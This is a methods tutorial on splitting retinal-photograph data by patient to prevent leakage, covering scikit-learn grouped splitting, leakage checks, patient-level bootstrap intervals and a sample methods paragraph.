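The hospital team has ten photographs of each of 100 patients, 20 of whom have diabetic retinopathy. The team splits the diseased and healthy patients separately, putting 14 diseased and 56 healthy patients in the training set, and 3 diseased and 12 healthy patients in each of the validation and test sets. The sets contain 700, 150 and 150 photographs, so the split is 70/15/15 for both patients and photographs.

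Most clinics photograph sick patients more often. Suppose that the 100 patients still have 1,000 photographs between them, but distributed like this:

- 10 diseased patients have 58 photographs each.
- 10 diseased patients have 10 each.
- 20 healthy patients have 10 each.
- 60 healthy patients have 2 each.

The test set still gets 3 diseased patients. It contains about 222 photographs if all three have 58 photographs each, and about 78 if none of them does. Each case occurs in roughly one draw in ten, so an exact 70/15/15 split of patients can put anywhere from 8% to 22% of the photographs in the test set.

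Stratifying by number of photographs as well narrows this range. Each group of 10 diseased patients sends 7 to the training set, and the other 3 go two to one set and one to the other. One possible result is:

| Set | Patients | With retinopathy | Photographs | Photographs of patients with retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70 | 14 | 700 | 476 |
| Validation | 15 | 3 | 174 | 126 |
| Test | 15 | 3 | 126 | 78 |

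The photographs are now split 70/17/13, and the team should leave them that way, because moving single photographs to get back to 70/15/15 would put patients in two sets again. A bigger concern is that seven people account for 406 of the 700 training photographs, so the team might use only some of those seven people's photographs in each epoch.

The score is also ambiguous when patients have different numbers of records. Suppose three test patients have the disease, and the program flags all 58 photographs of one and 5 of the 10 photographs of each of the other two. Its sensitivity is 87% if every photograph counts equally (68 of 78) and 67% if every patient does. Baygin and colleagues advise reporting both when group sizes differ. If the program will be used once on each new patient, the average over patients is closer to what the hospital needs to know.

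### Grouped splitting in scikit-learn

The simplest way to split by patient in scikit-learn is to apply `train_test_split` to a table with one row per patient, where it can stratify by diagnosis. The team first sets aside 15% of the patients for testing, then takes 17.6% of the rest for validation, which is about 15% of all patients.

Developers who prefer to work with the table of records can use `GroupShuffleSplit` and supply each record's patient number. According to scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit* page, the test size is a share of the patients rather than the records. The function doesn't stratify by diagnosis, so in the running example about one draw in 40 would leave no diseased patients in the test set.

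Grouped cross-validation puts all of a patient's records in the same fold. With five folds, the hospital team would have 20 patients in each, 4 of them diseased. Every patient gets a prediction from a model that did not train on their photographs. This takes no more model fits than splitting by record.

`GroupKFold` splits data by patient without regard to diagnosis. By default it tries to put the same number of records in each fold. With shuffling on, it instead balances the number of patients, regardless of how many records each has.

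`StratifiedGroupKFold` also tries to keep the share of each class similar across folds. It assigns patients one at a time, starting with those who have many records mostly of one class, and puts each in the fold that keeps the class shares most even. The example on scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* page has 17 records from eight groups, and 6 of the 17 records belong to the rarer class. That class makes up 50%, 33% and 20% of the records in the three folds. More even shares are possible only if the folds differ more in size. For example, folds of eight, six and three records could have shares of 38%, 33% and 33%.

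According to scikit-learn's manual, the method can also miss a perfect arrangement when one exists. It shuffles only patients with a similar class mix, so changing the seed may hardly change the folds. Repeating the cross-validation with new seeds could then make the score look more stable than it is.

If the team tunes settings by nested cross-validation, the inner folds also have to keep each patient's data together. Baygin and colleagues warn against grouping only the outer folds by patient. The outer score would still be fair because it comes from new patients, but the team would choose the model badly, picking settings that help it recognise patients it has already seen.

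### Checking the split

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No patient number in two sets | Patients divided between sets | One person with two numbers, relatives |
| Search for duplicates across sets | Copies saved under another name or number | Different images of the same person |
| Run with shuffled diagnoses | Models that recognise patients, and early steps that used the labels | Shortcuts through the hospital or machine, features that arrive too late, repeated use of the test set |
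| Intervals resampled by patient | False precision from counting records as patients | Every kind of leakage |

The first check takes one line of code for each pair of sets. The Python package trustcv, made for medical data, automates it and also checks for overlaps in time, location and site if the developer supplies those columns.

To find duplicates, the team can correlate shrunken test and training images, as in the brain-tumour audit, and inspect the closest pairs by eye. If the same scan appears under different patient numbers, the team should merge the numbers and redraw the split, because deleting the copy would leave the person's other images in both sets. The same steps apply to ready-made splits, such as the one in the retinal collection where Tampu and colleagues found a 92% overlap.

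The damage from duplicates depends on the task and the model. When Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20% of the people in one dataset, the correlation rose by 0.28 for attention problems and by 0.04 for age. In Roth's experiments with 10% duplicate rows, the effect was strongest for decision trees, which can memorise single records, and weakest for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier.

The shuffled-label run, in which the team randomly reassigns diagnoses among patients, has to repeat the whole analysis from the raw data. If the run starts from features already selected using the true diagnoses, the score can fall to 0.5 and the team can miss the error.

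One run with shuffled labels is weak evidence in a small study. With 3 diseased and 12 healthy test patients and one score per patient, a sound analysis can easily give an AUC anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 by chance. scikit-learn recommends more than 100 shuffles, which with five folds means over 500 model fits. A team whose network is slow to train can run only a few shuffles, and should then look for a large effect, like the 95% accuracy that Yagis and colleagues got on random labels.

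scikit-learn's own function for this, `permutation_test_score`, needs care. Without patient numbers it shuffles the labels of single records, which gives one patient contradictory labels. With patient numbers it shuffles only within each patient, which changes nothing if the patient has one diagnosis. The team has to shuffle the patient table itself.

The intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws whole patients from the test set. It is best to draw diseased and healthy patients separately, because otherwise, with 3 diseased patients among 15, about 3.5% of the draws would contain no diseased patients. Even with separate draws, three patients allow only ten combinations, so the team should also report the sensitivity for each of the three patients.

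*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* compared resampling single records with resampling whole subjects in simulations of repeated measurements. Resampling single records worked only when differences between subjects were negligible, while resampling whole subjects gave intervals that contained the true AUC close to 95% of the time or more. When Lübberstedt and colleagues computed intervals for blood-test sequences, resampling whole subjects widened them by a median factor of 1.47 on their own test set, and by 1.55 and 1.68 on two external cohorts.

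These intervals treat the model as fixed, so they leave out the variation from refitting it. *BRAFV600E-Informed TI-RADS Reclassification of Biopsy Eligibility in Thyroid Nodules*, which resampled patients because 8.2% of them had several nodules, notes this limitation. Computing an interval from the spread of the fold scores is not a good substitute. Roth found that the usual formula, which divides that spread by the square root of the number of folds, gives "95%" intervals that contain the true value only 55% of the time.

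### Hard cases

If a dataset lacks patient numbers, the original release, file names or image headers may still contain them. Lübberstedt and colleagues recovered the patient numbers for their external cohorts by regenerating the data batches they had used and matching them to the saved files. If none can be found, the team can split by the nearest known source, such as the slide or the scan.

As a last resort, a team can group images by resemblance. Wrongly grouping two patients together does little harm, while missing a match can leak a patient's data across splits, so a loose threshold is safer. If the threshold is too loose, though, chains of similar images can join nearly all patients into one group. A team that can't group its records should call its score a record-level score and test the model on another collection with known patients.

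With 20 or 30 patients, the team should cross-validate by patient, report each patient's result, and fix most settings in advance, because an extensive search is likely to fit noise. Small samples can also make comparisons between splitting methods misleading. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 people, ignoring family ties when splitting changed one correlation by between −0.34 and +0.25, although the effect in the full datasets was close to zero.

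When a disease is rare, cross-validation can't use more folds than there are diseased patients, because each fold needs at least one. If 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a 70/15/15 split leaves one or two of them for testing, while cross-validation tests all ten. Even then, detecting 8 of the 10 would give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 49% to 94%.

Some teams add diseased patients to the test set. This helps measure sensitivity but makes alarms look more trustworthy than they are. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, a model has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. When half of the test patients are diseased, 94% of its alarms are correct, but when 5% are diseased, only 47% are correct. The added patients should also come from the same hospitals as the healthy ones, or the model may learn to recognise the hospital.

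A patient whose label changes, such as someone who was healthy in 2021 and had retinopathy in 2024, still belongs in only one set. The team can stratify by whether a patient ever had the disease, or treat patients whose label changed as a separate group. The shuffled-label run should swap whole sequences of labels between patients with the same number of records. The bootstrap should draw all patients from one pool, since some have records in both classes.

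If the data include family numbers, the team can split by family instead of by patient, which keeps relatives together. The gain is probably small. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that dividing families between training and test data raised correlations by 0.00 to 0.02 in their full datasets. In a dataset of 563 twin pairs, the rise was 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two traits. They used linear models of brain connections, so the effect could be larger for genetic data, where relatives resemble each other far more.

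### A model methods paragraph

With only three diseased test patients, the hospital team would learn more from cross-validation by patient. If it uses a locked test set anyway, its paper could describe the split in the unequal example like this:

> We linked 1,000 retinal photographs to 100 patients by hospital number, then searched for near-identical images and found none shared between patients. We stratified the patients by diagnosis and number of photographs and assigned them at random, once and before any modelling, to training, validation and test sets in the ratio 70:15:15 (seed 417). The training set has 70 patients, 14 with retinopathy, and 700 photographs. The validation set has 15 patients, 3 with retinopathy, and 174 photographs. The test set has 15 patients, 3 with retinopathy, and 126 photographs. No patient is in more than one set. We fitted the normalisation on the training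 set, augmented only training photographs, and chose all settings and the cut-off score on the validation set. We used the test set once. We report sensitivity and specificity as averages over patients, with 95% intervals from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of patients, and we list the result for each patient with retinopathy. The supplement contains the code and the pseudonymous patient numbers in each set.
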